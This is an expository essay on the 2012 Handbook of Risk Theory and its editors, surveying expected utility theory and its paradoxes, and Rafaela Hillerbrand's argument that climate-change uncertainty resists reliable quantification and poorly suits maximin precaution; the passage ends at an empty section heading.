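# The Handbook of Risk Theory (2012) and Rafaela Hillerbrand's Part in It

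## The Handbook, its editors and its place in the philosophy of risk

The *Handbook of Risk Theory* is a two-volume reference work on what risk is, how people judge it, and how they ought to decide when something may go wrong. Springer published it in January 2012, and it runs to 1,187 pages. The philosopher Sabine Roeser was editor-in-chief, with Rafaela Hillerbrand, Per Sandin and Martin Peterson as co-editors. It opens with a joint introduction, followed by 45 chapters in six parts. The contributors come from mathematics and the natural sciences as well as from philosophy and the social sciences.

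| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. General issues | 3 | What philosophy can offer risk research; the concepts of risk and safety; levels of uncertainty |
| 2. Specific risks | 10 | Insurance and finance, forensic evidence, nanotechnology, medical trials, road safety, nuclear waste, climate change, earthquakes and others |
| 3. Decision theory and risk | 8 | How a rational person would choose when the outcome is not certain |
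| 4. Risk perception | 7 | How people in fact judge risks, and how to inform them |
| 5. Risk ethics | 10 | When it is acceptable to expose people to danger; fairness, trust, responsibility, precaution |
| 6. Risk in society | 7 | Sociology of risk, gender, regulation, the role of experts |

The editors used the same introduction to open *Essentials of Risk Theory* (2013), a short textbook that Roeser, Hillerbrand and colleagues drew from the Handbook. In it they explain that hazards come before most of the theory because having to react to real dangers leads people to reflect on risk. In her chapter in the part on hazards, "Climate Change as Risk?", Hillerbrand argues that climate modellers cannot quantify all of their uncertainty.

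### The editors

Roeser trained in fine arts, philosophy and political science, taught at Delft and Twente in the Netherlands, and studied the role of moral emotions in judgments about risk. Sandin had written his dissertation at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm on the precautionary principle, a family of principles that call for early action against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. Peterson took his doctorate at the same institute and had written two books on decision theory. Roeser and Sandin each contributed a chapter on their own specialty (Sandin with Marko Ahteensuu), while Peterson is named as an author only on the introduction.

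Hillerbrand came to the subject from both physics and philosophy. She has a doctorate in philosophy from Erlangen (2003) and one in theoretical physics from Münster (2007), according to *Prof. Dr. Dr. Rafaela Hillerbrand*, her page at ITAS, the technology-assessment institute in Karlsruhe where she now works. From 2006 to 2008 she was a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A speaker's biography for the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* describes her aim in those years as improving risk assessments, above all for catastrophes, and mentions a prize for her work on turbulence in fluids.

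From 2009 to 2012 she led a group on the ethics of energy technology at RWTH Aachen University, where she did her work on the Handbook. In the acknowledgments she thanks, among others, a Peter Taylor for discussions. He is presumably the Peter R. Taylor who wrote the chapter on how insurers measure risk and what their models miss. She moved to Delft in 2012 and to Karlsruhe in 2015, and in 2016 she and Roeser published another joint paper on risk.

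The editors do not say in the acknowledgments who drafted which parts of the introduction or who oversaw which chapters. The introduction's views therefore belong to all four editors, and only Hillerbrand's own chapter is evidence of what she herself thinks.

### Some basic ideas

Much of the book turns on a few distinctions, and one invented case is enough to show them. Suppose a town must choose between two stores for a dangerous chemical. The old design has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a leak that kills one worker. The new design has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 100 people. Multiply each probability by the number of deaths:

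- old store: 1/100 × 1 = 0.01 deaths a year
- new store: 1/10,000 × 100 = 0.01 deaths a year

In the standard technical sense, risk is the probability of an unwanted outcome combined with its severity, usually by multiplying them, so the two stores carry the same risk. Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Handbook's opening survey, also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007, revised 2022). In it he lists five common meanings of the word and traces the use of this one in risk analysis to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. Some analysts accept no other meaning. In everyday speech, "risk" means only that something bad may or may not happen.

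In his Handbook chapter, Hansson objects to the technical sense of "risk". The two stores may be equally serious dangers, but people dispute this. Some hold that a rare catastrophe deserves more weight than the multiplication gives it, and a definition that makes the two risks identical rules out their view by choice of words. He would call the product "expected damage" rather than redefine "risk".

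The two probabilities also come from different sources. Say that stores of the old design have run for 2,000 store-years in total and leaked 20 times. Then 1 in 100 is an observed frequency. Nobody has yet built the new design, so its 1 in 10,000 can only express how strongly the engineers believe that it will hold. Frequentists take a probability to be something like a long-run rate in the world, while Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief, also called a subjective probability. The difference matters for the town because if the engineers' estimate is ten times too low, the new store's figure is 0.1 deaths a year rather than 0.01, and nobody can tell from the figure alone whether it came from records or from judgment.

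In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for what people can measure and called the rest "uncertainty". In a chapter that Roeser and colleagues chose for the textbook, Hauke Riesch acknowledges that this distinction has been very influential, especially among sociologists, but finds it unfortunate because people already used "risk" to mean probability times harm. Decision theorists make a similar distinction. They call a choice "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or incomplete. Hansson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, by this definition, almost all real choices are made under uncertainty, because only textbook dice and coins have probabilities that anyone knows for sure. Treating a real problem as a decision under risk simplifies it, often usefully.

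The last distinction is between descriptive and normative claims. A survey finding that most residents prefer the old store is a descriptive claim about what they want. "They should be indifferent, since the expected deaths are equal" is a normative claim about rational choice. "It would be unfair to put the whole danger on one worker" is a normative claim about morals. The editors organized the book around this distinction, with rational choice in Part 3, actual judgments in Part 4 and moral claims in Part 5.

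### What the editors hold in common

Most of the 23-page introduction consists of one-paragraph chapter summaries. Neelke Doorn, a philosopher at Delft, wrote in her review of the *Handbook of Risk Theory* for *Science and Engineering Ethics* (Doorn 2012) that the editors had chosen not to write a substantive introduction and had not added a concluding section. She found the choice understandable because the book is a handbook and not an edited volume. She seems to think that readers go to a handbook for single chapters and don't expect a thesis to run through it.

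That description is fair, but the editors do take positions in places. In their closing paragraph they say that one point emerges from practically all the contributions, that "risk involves statistics as much as ethics and social values". They add that there are no final answers on how to deal with risk and probably never will be. They do see a consensus that people should approach risk from several perspectives, including those of the public and anyone with a stake in the outcome. For this, a society needs sound political institutions and sound science, in which the editors include the social sciences and the humanities.

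"Practically all" is too strong, at least by the editors' own summaries. They describe chapters on the history of expected utility in economics, on how courts should weigh forensic evidence by likelihood ratios, and on the paradoxes of rational choice, all without mentioning ethics or social values. The sentence is better read as the editors' own view, which many of their contributors share. They give a decent argument for it when they introduce the part on ethics: someone has to decide which unwanted outcomes to count. Whoever arrived at 0.01 for the two chemical stores had already decided to count deaths and leave out injuries, evacuations and fear.

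### How new is the philosophy of risk?

Springer advertised the *Handbook of Risk Theory* as an overview of "a major new field of research", and a bookseller's description calls it the first handbook on the topic from a philosophical perspective. The claim to be first applies only to handbooks, because philosophers had already published collections on risk, including *The Ethics of Technological Risk* (2009), which Roeser edited with Lotte Asveld. Doorn considers the Handbook's ethics part a useful update of that book. Two of the Handbook's contributors give different answers to whether the field itself is new.

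Hansson (2012) supports the claim of newness in *A Panorama of the Philosophy of Risk*, where he calls philosophy's role in the development of the risk sciences "rather limited". Modern risk research began in the 1960s and 1970s with chemicals and nuclear power. Toxicologists, epidemiologists and engineers did the work, and the philosophers who took an interest were mostly outside critics. Their main achievement was to show that supposedly value-free assessments contained values. Hansson's example is radiation. By the best estimates he had, the cancer risk from a given dose is about 40% higher for women than for men, yet regulators base the recommended exposure limits on a population average. Using the average is a moral choice about whom to protect, but it is easy to miss because the safety standard gives only a number.

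Hansson thinks philosophers can help with this sort of thing using tools they already have. They can clarify terms, separate facts from values and catch bad arguments, such as the argument that people should accept a new risk because it is smaller than one they already accept. (The new risk may bring no benefit, or fall on somebody else.)

But he also thinks that risk poses a problem for philosophy itself, because most of its traditional theories assume a deterministic world, in which an agent knows what each act will lead to. This assumption appears in the stock examples of ethics, such as the trolley problem, in which a bystander knows for certain that diverting a runaway trolley will kill one person instead of five. Drivers, doctors and engineers are rarely that certain about the results of their acts. The usual defence is a division of labour in which moral philosophers evaluate the possible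 outcomes and decision theorists then add the probabilities.

Hansson replies with a case of Russian roulette. Someone spins the cylinder of a revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, but the gun does not fire and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say that the shooter has still wronged the stranger. The wrong lies in taking the risk. It is not part of the outcome "stranger dead", which did not happen, or of the outcome "stranger unharmed", which contains nothing bad, so someone who only weighs outcomes by their probabilities leaves it out. A defender of the division of labour could include the recklessness in the description of the outcomes. Hansson considers this move in his encyclopedia entry and rejects it, arguing that risk-taking is not a property of any single outcome.

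Douglas MacLean takes the opposing view in "Ethics and Risk", the chapter that opens Part 5. According to Roeser and colleagues' summary, he argues that the widespread belief that traditional ethics has little to say about risk is not entirely true. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill discussed principles for risky decisions, and Robert Nozick devoted a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to them. So at least two traditions, utilitarianism and natural rights theory, had addressed risk.

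Nozick's book dates from 1974, so it is weak evidence that the subject is old. MacLean is also more cautious in the chapter's abstract than the editors' summary suggests. The abstract makes two claims that Hansson could accept: moral philosophers did not discuss risk extensively before the 1970s, and the familiar notions of harm, compensation and individual rights do not add up to a satisfactory account of it.

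The two also start from Nozick's puzzle about whether people's right not to be killed also forbids acts that merely raise the chance of their death. If it forbids all such acts, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. If it forbids only those above some threshold of probability, the threshold needs a justification. The rights tradition offers none, since even the theft of a penny counts as a violation in that tradition.

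Hansson's proposal, which he calls preliminary, is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, one resident may drive through town, putting others at risk, because the others may do the same. He acknowledges that the proposal runs into difficulty when people disagree widely about the size of the risks and benefits.

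The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much credit Bentham and Mill deserve. Later writers lean towards Hansson. McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, writes that a reader could easily get the impression that most moral philosophers have taken little interest in probability, though he allows for important exceptions. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, observe that risk has a shorter history than responsibility as a topic in ethics. "New field" is therefore about right for the ethics of risk, but it is wrong for the theory of rational choice. The editors themselves trace decision theory's model of rational choice to David Hume and its mathematics to Daniel Bernoulli, both in the eighteenth century.

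### Reception and the short version

Doorn judged the Handbook excellent. She singled out the chapter on the economics of risk, liked the fact that each chapter has its own contents list and references, and thought that many chapters would suit postgraduate courses. Her one serious criticism was that the part on risk perception lacked a discussion of the ethics of risk communication. Her praise carries somewhat less weight because she belonged to the same Dutch centre for ethics and technology as Peterson and Roeser, and Roeser was its managing director. The only other review Springer quotes comes from the *Outward Bound International Journal*, whose reviewer called the book a "magnum opus".

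There is little evidence of later use. The bibliography of Hansson's encyclopedia entry, as revised in 2022, does not include the Handbook, even though he wrote a chapter for it and the entry covers many of the same topics. In 2024 Springer's page for the editors' *Introduction to Risk Theory* (2012) listed 9,762 accesses and four citations. Many people had evidently opened the introduction, but its citation count is a poor measure of the whole book's use, because few scholars cite a set of summaries.

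More students have probably read the short version, *Essentials of Risk Theory*, than the full Handbook. The 148-page book came out in November 2012 with a 2013 copyright date, and the editors meant it for undergraduate and graduate courses. It has an introduction and four chapters: Riesch on levels of uncertainty, Melissa Finucane on feelings in risk perception, Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist on the sociology of risk, and Ibo van de Poel and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist on responsibility. The editors call the selection representative, but it includes nothing from Part 2, which contains Hillerbrand's chapter, or from the eight chapters on decision theory. A student who reads only the short book therefore gets the theory of rational choice from a few pages of the introduction.

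## The position that risks should be weighed by expected utility

The mainstream view among decision theorists, as Roeser and colleagues describe it, is that a rational person may have any beliefs and desires, provided the resulting choices maximize expected utility. Gruene-Yanoff (2011) points out in *Paradoxes of Rational Choice Theory* that someone who is rational in this sense may believe that the moon is made of green cheese, or want to waste his life, as long as his beliefs, desires and choices fit together.

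To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(act) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p is how likely the person thinks each one is, and u is how much she wants it. Take the town with the two chemical stores. Suppose the council thinks that an explosion killing 100 people would be 300 times as bad as a leak killing one, because it would destroy the community as well. If the single death has a utility of −1 and a year without accidents has 0, then:

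- old store: 1/100 × −1 = −0.01
- new store: 1/10,000 × −300 = −0.03

The council should keep the old design, even though both designs have the same expected number of deaths. So people who think that a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths object to counting deaths, not to expected utility.

### What a representation theorem proves

Critics ask why a rational person should maximize expected utility, and how anyone could measure the strength of a belief or a desire. In *A Rational Approach to Risk?*, Beisbart (2012) writes that the common answer to both questions is a representation theorem. This is a proof that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

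The best-known version comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered preferences among "lotteries", meaning any mixture of outcomes with known probabilities. The main axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a lottery containing X to an otherwise identical lottery containing Y.
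- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a person's best outcome is a trip to Miami, her worst is nothing, and $1,000 lies in between. Give the trip a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. By continuity, she likes some chance of the trip exactly as much as $1,000 for certain. If that chance is 70%, $1,000 has a utility of 0.7. Now offer her a lottery with an even chance of $1,000 or the trip. By independence, she can replace the $1,000 with a 70% chance of the trip without making the lottery better or worse. She then has a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 85% chance of the trip, and 0.85 is also the lottery's expected utility. Every other lottery reduces in the same way to a chance of the trip equal to its expected utility. Since she prefers a higher chance of the trip to a lower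 one, she prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

In this version the probabilities are given. In a paper he wrote in 1926, Frank Ramsey had already sketched a way to derive them from preferences too, using eight axioms, and Leonard Savage developed roughly the same idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As a simplified example, suppose a farmer would just as soon win $100 if it rains tomorrow as win $100 if someone draws a black ball from an urn with 30 black balls out of 100. Then her subjective probability of rain is 0.3. Many other theorists have proved similar results from different axioms. In *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of work up to 1980, Fishburn lists eleven authors or teams.

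None of this shows that anyone reasons by multiplying and adding. The farmer may never have heard of probability. Roeser and colleagues make this point, and *Decision Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, uses it to defend the theory, arguing that maximizing expected utility is a standard for assessing choices and that people can meet it without doing the sums.

It is less clear whether the theorems answer the critics' two questions. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that the theorems can't be used to define degrees of belief and desire or to justify the rule of maximizing expected utility. I think the second claim is hard to reject, at least for the theorems taken alone, because a proof that starts from the axioms gives no reason to obey them.

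### What problem the theory solves

Jensen (2012), in *A Philosophical Assessment of Decision Theory*, argues that the slogan "maximize expected utility" misdescribes the modern theory. The slogan comes from classical decision theory, which started with the values of outcomes and worked out which acts to prefer. Modern theorists start with preferences among acts and derive the utilities from them. The modern theory's only advice is to obey its axioms. For the town, −300 therefore summarizes preferences the council already has, rather than measuring how bad an explosion would be. It can't help a council that has not yet formed any preferences.

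The best reply is that people are surer of some preferences than of others. The council can arrive at −300 by making simple comparisons, and the axioms then commit it to an answer in the harder choice between the stores.

According to the editors' summary, Jensen thinks modern decision theory may be most plausibly read as an account of what is good for a person and how to combine the goods within one life. But in his abstract he rejects the maxim "maximize expected goodness". Suppose that good comes in measurable units and a patient prefers 45 units for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing. Under the maxim, her choice is a mistake, because the gamble has an expected 50 units. Expected utility theory allows her choice, because her utility may rise more slowly than the good does. If utility is the square root of good, the certain option has a utility of about 6.7 and the gamble has an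 expected utility of 5.

### Why obey the axioms?

The usual answer is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. In a "money pump", someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a cent for each swap and end up with her original drink, three cents poorer. In a "Dutch book", the loss comes from inconsistent probabilities. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 will pay 60 cents for a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins, so she spends $1.20 to get back exactly $1.

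Gruene-Yanoff finds neither argument very convincing if taken literally, because people can refuse the trades. He describes another defence, in which theorists test the axioms against their intuitions about particular cases and revise whichever they trust less. Savage accepted such a test, writing that anyone whose preferences still conflicted with his axiom after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the axiom.

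The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a test case for transitivity. A man wears a device that gives him a continuous electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up. Eventually he is in such pain that he would return all the money to get back to zero. His preferences are circular, yet each one seems reasonable. Defenders of transitivity reply that if he tried each setting many times, he would report pain slightly more often at some settings than at the ones just below. He therefore has a reason to stop somewhere, and his preferences are no longer circular. Gruene-Yanoff counts this among the clear cases in which the argument is at fault rather than the axiom.

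### The theory at work in economics

Eeckhoudt and Loubergé (2012), in *The Economics of Risk*, survey how economists have used expected utility theory since the 1940s, with applications to insurance. For example, a household with $10,000 and a 10% chance of losing $6,400 of it in a fire has an expected loss of $640. If its utility is the square root of its wealth, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Without insurance, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, the same as the utility of having $9,216 for certain. It should therefore pay up to $784 for full insurance, which is $144 more than its expected loss.

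Economists call this risk aversion. It also explains why insurance can benefit both sides. A company with thousands of such policies pays out about $640 on each, so any price between that and $784 can leave both sides better off, administrative costs aside. A household with $40,000 facing the same loss would pay only about $665. Later economists added "prudence", the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain.

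Eeckhoudt and Loubergé use only the mainstream model. They leave out loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, although they acknowledge that it is common in markets. This omission matters more for predicting what people do than for advising them.

### Infinite prizes and sure things

Beisbart opens his chapter with the St Petersburg game, and the editors use it to introduce Gruene-Yanoff's. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars:

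- heads on the first toss: 1/2 × $2 = $1
- heads on the second: 1/4 × $4 = $1
- heads on the third: 1/8 × $8 = $1

The series never ends, so the expected payoff is infinite, and a person who maximizes expected money should pay any price to play. But if she pays a million dollars, she has a 7 in 8 chance of winning $8 or less and about a 1 in 524,000 chance of coming out ahead. The editors credit the puzzle to Daniel Bernoulli, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, in 1713.

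Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to count utility instead of money. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as $4 for certain. But if the prizes grow fast enough for utility to double with each toss, expected utility is infinite too. A practical reply is that no bank could pay such prizes. If the most it can pay is 2³⁰ dollars, about a billion, the expected payoff of the original game is only $31. The theoretical reply is that utility has an upper limit, which solves the problem but is awkward for anyone who thinks that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good.

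The economist Maurice Allais aimed at the independence axiom. Gruene-Yanoff presents his problem as two choices:

| | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | A: 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400, 1% chance of nothing | B: $2,400 for certain |
| Second choice | C: 33% chance of $2,500, 67% chance of nothing | D: 34% chance of $2,400, 66% chance of nothing |

When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put these choices to 72 people, 82% chose B and 83% chose C. No utilities fit both answers. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing B over A means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and choosing C over D means that it is smaller.

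Savage was drawn to such preferences himself, but after redescribing the options he changed one of his answers and concluded that he had corrected an error. Many decision theorists agree with him, while others have built theories that permit the common answers. Gruene-Yanoff considers it an open question whether those answers are mistaken. The survey result alone cannot settle it, since a large majority can make the same mistake.

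### Probabilities that nobody trusts

Nils-Eric Sahlin asks how much the quality of information should matter. In the editors' version of his example, a meteorologist says the probability of rain tomorrow is 50%, and so does a three-year-old who knows nothing about the weather. The expected utility formula gives the same result in both cases, although the meteorologist's estimate is plainly better.

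A defender can say that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. Dark clouds should change the child's 50% estimate much more than the meteorologist's, so a second opinion is worth more in the child's case. This is a good reply when there is time to get a second opinion, but it does not help someone who must decide now.

People do seem to care about the difference even then. Weirich's *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, a paper separate from his Handbook chapter, gives a simple version of a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or green. No single set of probabilities fits these preferences, because red and green cannot both be less likely in the second urn than in the first.

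In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, first published in 1982, Gärdenfors and Sahlin respond by giving up the single set of probabilities. Weirich explains that under their rule, a person keeps every probability that is reliable enough, works out the lowest expected utility of each option, and picks the option for which it is highest. If she thinks the second urn's chance of red could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a $100 bet on red has a lowest expected value of $30, compared with $50 for the first urn. With full information, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility. With no information, it becomes the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

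Weirich would keep expected utility and describe the outcomes more fully. Winning $100 after taking a gamble one dislikes is slightly worse than winning $100 without it, so every outcome of betting on the second urn loses some utility. This explains the common preference, but if theorists may add any attitude to the outcomes, they can make almost any choice look rational, and the axioms rule out very little. Hansson's objection to including the shooter's recklessness in the outcomes of Russian roulette is related. Two further disputes are whether a subjective figure can replace a missing probability at all and whether, as Peter Taylor argues, the model behind a figure may be wrong.

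### Missing scales and missing numbers

In his Handbook chapter, Weirich discusses choices in which several things matter. The editors give the example of buying a car, where the buyer has to decide how many dollars extra safety is worth. A multi-attribute approach measures money in dollars and safety in its own unit, without assuming that the two share a scale.

Defenders of a single scale can point out that buyers have to choose anyway. Someone who pays $2,000 more for a car that reduces her chance of a fatal crash by 1 in 5,000 pays at a rate of $10 million per death avoided. A version of the money pump also applies to people who cannot compare their options. Suppose a buyer cannot rank a safe car against a cheap one, even when the safe car comes with free winter tyres. She might swap the safe car with tyres for the cheap car, and then the cheap car for the safe one without tyres. Neither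 swap seems wrong to her, but she has lost the tyres. She can avoid this by remembering her earlier choices, so the argument shows that incomplete preferences carry a danger, not that they are irrational.

John Welch addresses the complaint that people rarely have numbers for real decisions. In *Decision Theory and Rational Choice* (Welch 2009), a set of slides from a talk, he quotes the philosopher William Irvine's verdict that decision theory is "pretty much useless" for life's biggest decisions, such as whether to marry. Welch calls the problem "numeric poverty". He proposes, there and in a later book, using the standard theory whenever numbers are available and comparisons when they are not. Someone choosing between two jobs may be unable to put a probability on success in either. But if success is more plausible in the first job and at least as desirable, and failure would be equally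 bad in both, she can choose the first without any figures. Comparisons don't settle the choice when the likelier success is also the less desirable one, because she would then need to know how much likelier and how much less desirable it is, and she lacks that information.

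## Hillerbrand's position: some uncertainty cannot be put into numbers

Expected utility theory requires a probability for every outcome that matters. In "Climate Change as Risk?", Hillerbrand argues that nobody can supply all the probabilities that a decision about climate change requires. According to Roeser and colleagues, she holds that decision makers can neither ignore this uncertainty nor quantify it by assigning subjective probabilities. In her abstract, she adds that the usual alternative, the precautionary principle, cannot deal properly with fairness between nations or generations.

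Parts of the chapter come from her article "Epistemic Uncertainties in Climate Predictions", published in *Climate Change and Intergenerational Justice* (2009), a themed issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review. There she sets out the argument step by step. She asks only what rule people should use to decide how far emissions should fall.

### From emissions to human lives

Hillerbrand assumes that the state of the climate matters morally because of what it does to people (or to other sentient beings, she notes). A rise in the global mean temperature is therefore not bad in itself. To find out how bad its effects would be, researchers have to go through three stages:

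1. Energy scenarios describe how much greenhouse gas people will emit.
2. Climate models use those emissions to predict temperatures and other features of the climate.
3. Impact models, mostly the work of economists, use the predicted climate to estimate effects on the length and quality of human lives.

Nobody can judge what people ought to do until then. Hillerbrand complains that people in the public debate often draw moral conclusions directly from the climate models.

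Errors in each stage also carry over into the next, as Hillerbrand and the climate scientist Michael Ghil pointed out in *Anthropogenic Climate Change* (2008). They borrow an example that shows why the last stage is so hard. A century ago, icebergs were a serious climatic threat to travel between Europe and North America, and one sank the Titanic. Fifty years later, travellers were flying over them. Even a perfect forecast of the icebergs would not have predicted the harm well, because the harm also depended on how people would travel.

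### Wrong numbers and missing causes

Some of the uncertainty is easy to put into numbers. If modellers don't know the exact value of a parameter, or the exact state of the climate at the start, they can run the model many times with different values. If 90% of the runs give warming of between 2 and 4 degrees, that range is a fair measure of the uncertainty about the inputs.

Running a model many times does not show whether it contains the right causes. Hillerbrand makes this point most clearly in *Unsicherheiten in der Klimavorhersage als Herausforderung für die Entscheidungstheorie* (2009), the German version of the article. A model may leave out a relevant cause because nobody fully understands it, or represent it too coarsely because computers are not powerful enough. Every run then has the same gap, so more runs will not reveal it. She thinks the problem is especially bad in the energy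 scenarios and the impact models.

Hauke Riesch draws a finer set of distinctions in the chapter that Roeser and colleagues reprinted. He lists five things people can be uncertain about, and one of his cases is a plan to store carbon dioxide underground:

| Level | Object of the uncertainty | In the case of carbon storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The outcome | The chance of harm that the risk assessment gives |
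| 2 | The parameters | The state of the rock, the faults and the old wells |
| 3 | The model | Whether models from the oil and gas industry suit carbon dioxide |
| 4 | Known inadequacies | Leakage routes that analysts have listed but know too little about to model |
| 5 | Unknown inadequacies | Whatever nobody has thought of |

The uncertainties that Hillerbrand considers quantifiable belong to levels 1 and 2, and the missing causes she describes belong to levels 3 to 5. Riesch is more optimistic than she is about level 3, where he favours a Bayesian comparison of how likely each model is to be right. But he thinks that levels 4 and 5 dominate in climate modelling, and he cites her article on how hard it is for experts to communicate uncertainties they cannot quantify.

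His scheme also points to a weakness in the article. Riesch finds all five levels in every case he looks at, even a lottery, where the player has to trust that the operator is honest. Hillerbrand claims that climate change differs from nuclear power, including waste disposal, because there is a reliable basis for assigning probabilities to nuclear risks. But in their summary of Behnam Taebi's chapter on nuclear waste, the editors refer to "immeasurable uncertainties" about whether rock will stay stable for thousands of years. In the German version, Hillerbrand makes the claim only for some nuclear risks, and by 2012 she was arguing that the problems of climate models arise in modelling any complex system. The difference between climate change and nuclear waste is better seen as one of degree.

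Peter Taylor, who based part of his Handbook chapter on an unpublished piece he had written with Hillerbrand, thinks that some model error can be measured. The editors say he shows how to quantify "model risk", the risk that the model of a hazard is inadequate. This is plausible for insurers, who can check how often their earlier models failed. It is less plausible for the effects of man-made warming on people a century from now, since nobody has a record of similar forecasts to check. Taylor also discusses risks that the model leaves out, which he calls "risk outside the box".

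### Why not ignore it, or guess?

Hillerbrand argues against ignoring the uncertainty because decisions should rest on the best knowledge available. For environmental problems, that knowledge comes from science and consists of the forecasts together with what scientists know about their reliability. Anyone who uses the forecasts but leaves out the doubts discards part of the evidence. Waiting for better models does not help, because the climate responds slowly and it may be too late to act once the effects appear.

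An invented example shows what is at stake in guessing. A government has a budget of 10, which it can spend on preventing either a possible catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 or a certain harm with a loss of 40. It cannot do both. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the total losses are:

| | No catastrophe in store | Catastrophe in store | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent the catastrophe | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 50 |
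| Prevent the certain harm | 10 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 | 10 + 1,000p |

Expected utility favours preventing the catastrophe only if 10 + 1,000p is more than 50, so p must be above 4%. If p is 0.1% in one model and 5% in another, preventing the certain harm has an expected loss of 11 under the first model and 60 under the second. The government should therefore prevent the certain harm if it believes the first model, and the catastrophe if it believes the second.

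A Bayesian would assign a subjective probability to each model. Hillerbrand objects that there is no reliable basis for choosing the initial probabilities. Bayesians usually reply that new evidence will correct a bad starting point, but the climate reacts so slowly that the evidence will not arrive in time. She also rejects Laplace's rule of treating all possibilities as equally probable when nothing favours one over another, because scientists do know something about which effects are more likely and the rule ignores that knowledge.

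Much of what scientists know is hard to write down. By working in a field, they learn how far to trust a method, a theory or a research group, but they can rarely express this trust as a number. Hillerbrand compares them to speakers of a language that outsiders have not learned.

The Bayesian has a good reply, which is that the government has to spend the money on something. If it minimizes expected loss and chooses to prevent the certain harm, it is committed to putting the probability of the catastrophe below 4%. It should say so openly, so that critics can dispute the figure. The figure doesn't have to be precise. If one of the two models is right, the government should prevent the catastrophe only if it is more than about 80% confident in the pessimistic one, so an official who can't say whether her confidence is 30% or 50% still knows to prevent the certain harm.

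This works when confidence is clearly on one side of the line. It works less well if both models omit the same important cause, because p could then be well outside the range from 0.1% to 5%. The Bayesian can assign some probability to neither model being right, but has little basis for estimating how likely the catastrophe would be in that case. So the reply shows that people can always produce a number and that doing so is often useful, but it does not show that the number is reliable. Hillerbrand's claim is most defensible if "cannot be quantified" means "cannot be quantified reliably".

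### The case against precaution as a maximin rule

When probabilities are missing, people often turn to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hillerbrand regards this as a reminder to take uncertain forecasts seriously, which does not tell anyone what to do. Strong forms call for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm, even if scientists have not fully established the causes. She interprets these as versions of the maximin rule, which is to judge each option only by its worst outcome.

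In the example, the worst outcome of preventing the catastrophe is a loss of 50, and the worst outcome of preventing the certain harm is a loss of 1,010. Someone following maximin would therefore prevent the catastrophe at any p above zero, even one in a billion.

Her main objection is that people apply the precautionary principle to climate change as if nothing else needed the money. The economist Nicholas Stern had estimated that 1% of the world's gross domestic product would be enough to avoid the major hazards. In the Intergenerational Justice Review, she puts that amount at about $450 billion a year. By an estimate of the time, it would have cost $1.3 billion a year to give 80% of rural Africans access to water and sanitation by 2015. She argues that anyone who puts the climate first must justify ranking it above other needs, and that the precautionary principle does not provide that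 justification. She does not conclude that water should come first.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the water programme would have cost less than 0.3% of the climate programme and rich countries could have paid for both. Hillerbrand answers that societies will spend only so much on altruistic purposes, and that water is one of many claims on that money. This is realistic, but it means the conflict depends on how generous voters are as well as on the decision rule.

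Her second objection does not depend on these figures. If the worst case of climate change is worse than all other suffering, maximin requires people to prevent it whatever the sacrifice, even if that means leaving others in misery that is certain. Scientists know that the misery is certain and the worst case is not, even if they can't say how uncertain it is, but maximin does not take this into account. The invented example supports her here, because few people would accept a certain loss of 40 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,000.

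She objects to using the principle for global warming, not to the principle itself. She also says the objection would need refining if the worst case were the end of human life on Earth, which she thought the evidence ruled out for climate change.

### Precaution without maximin

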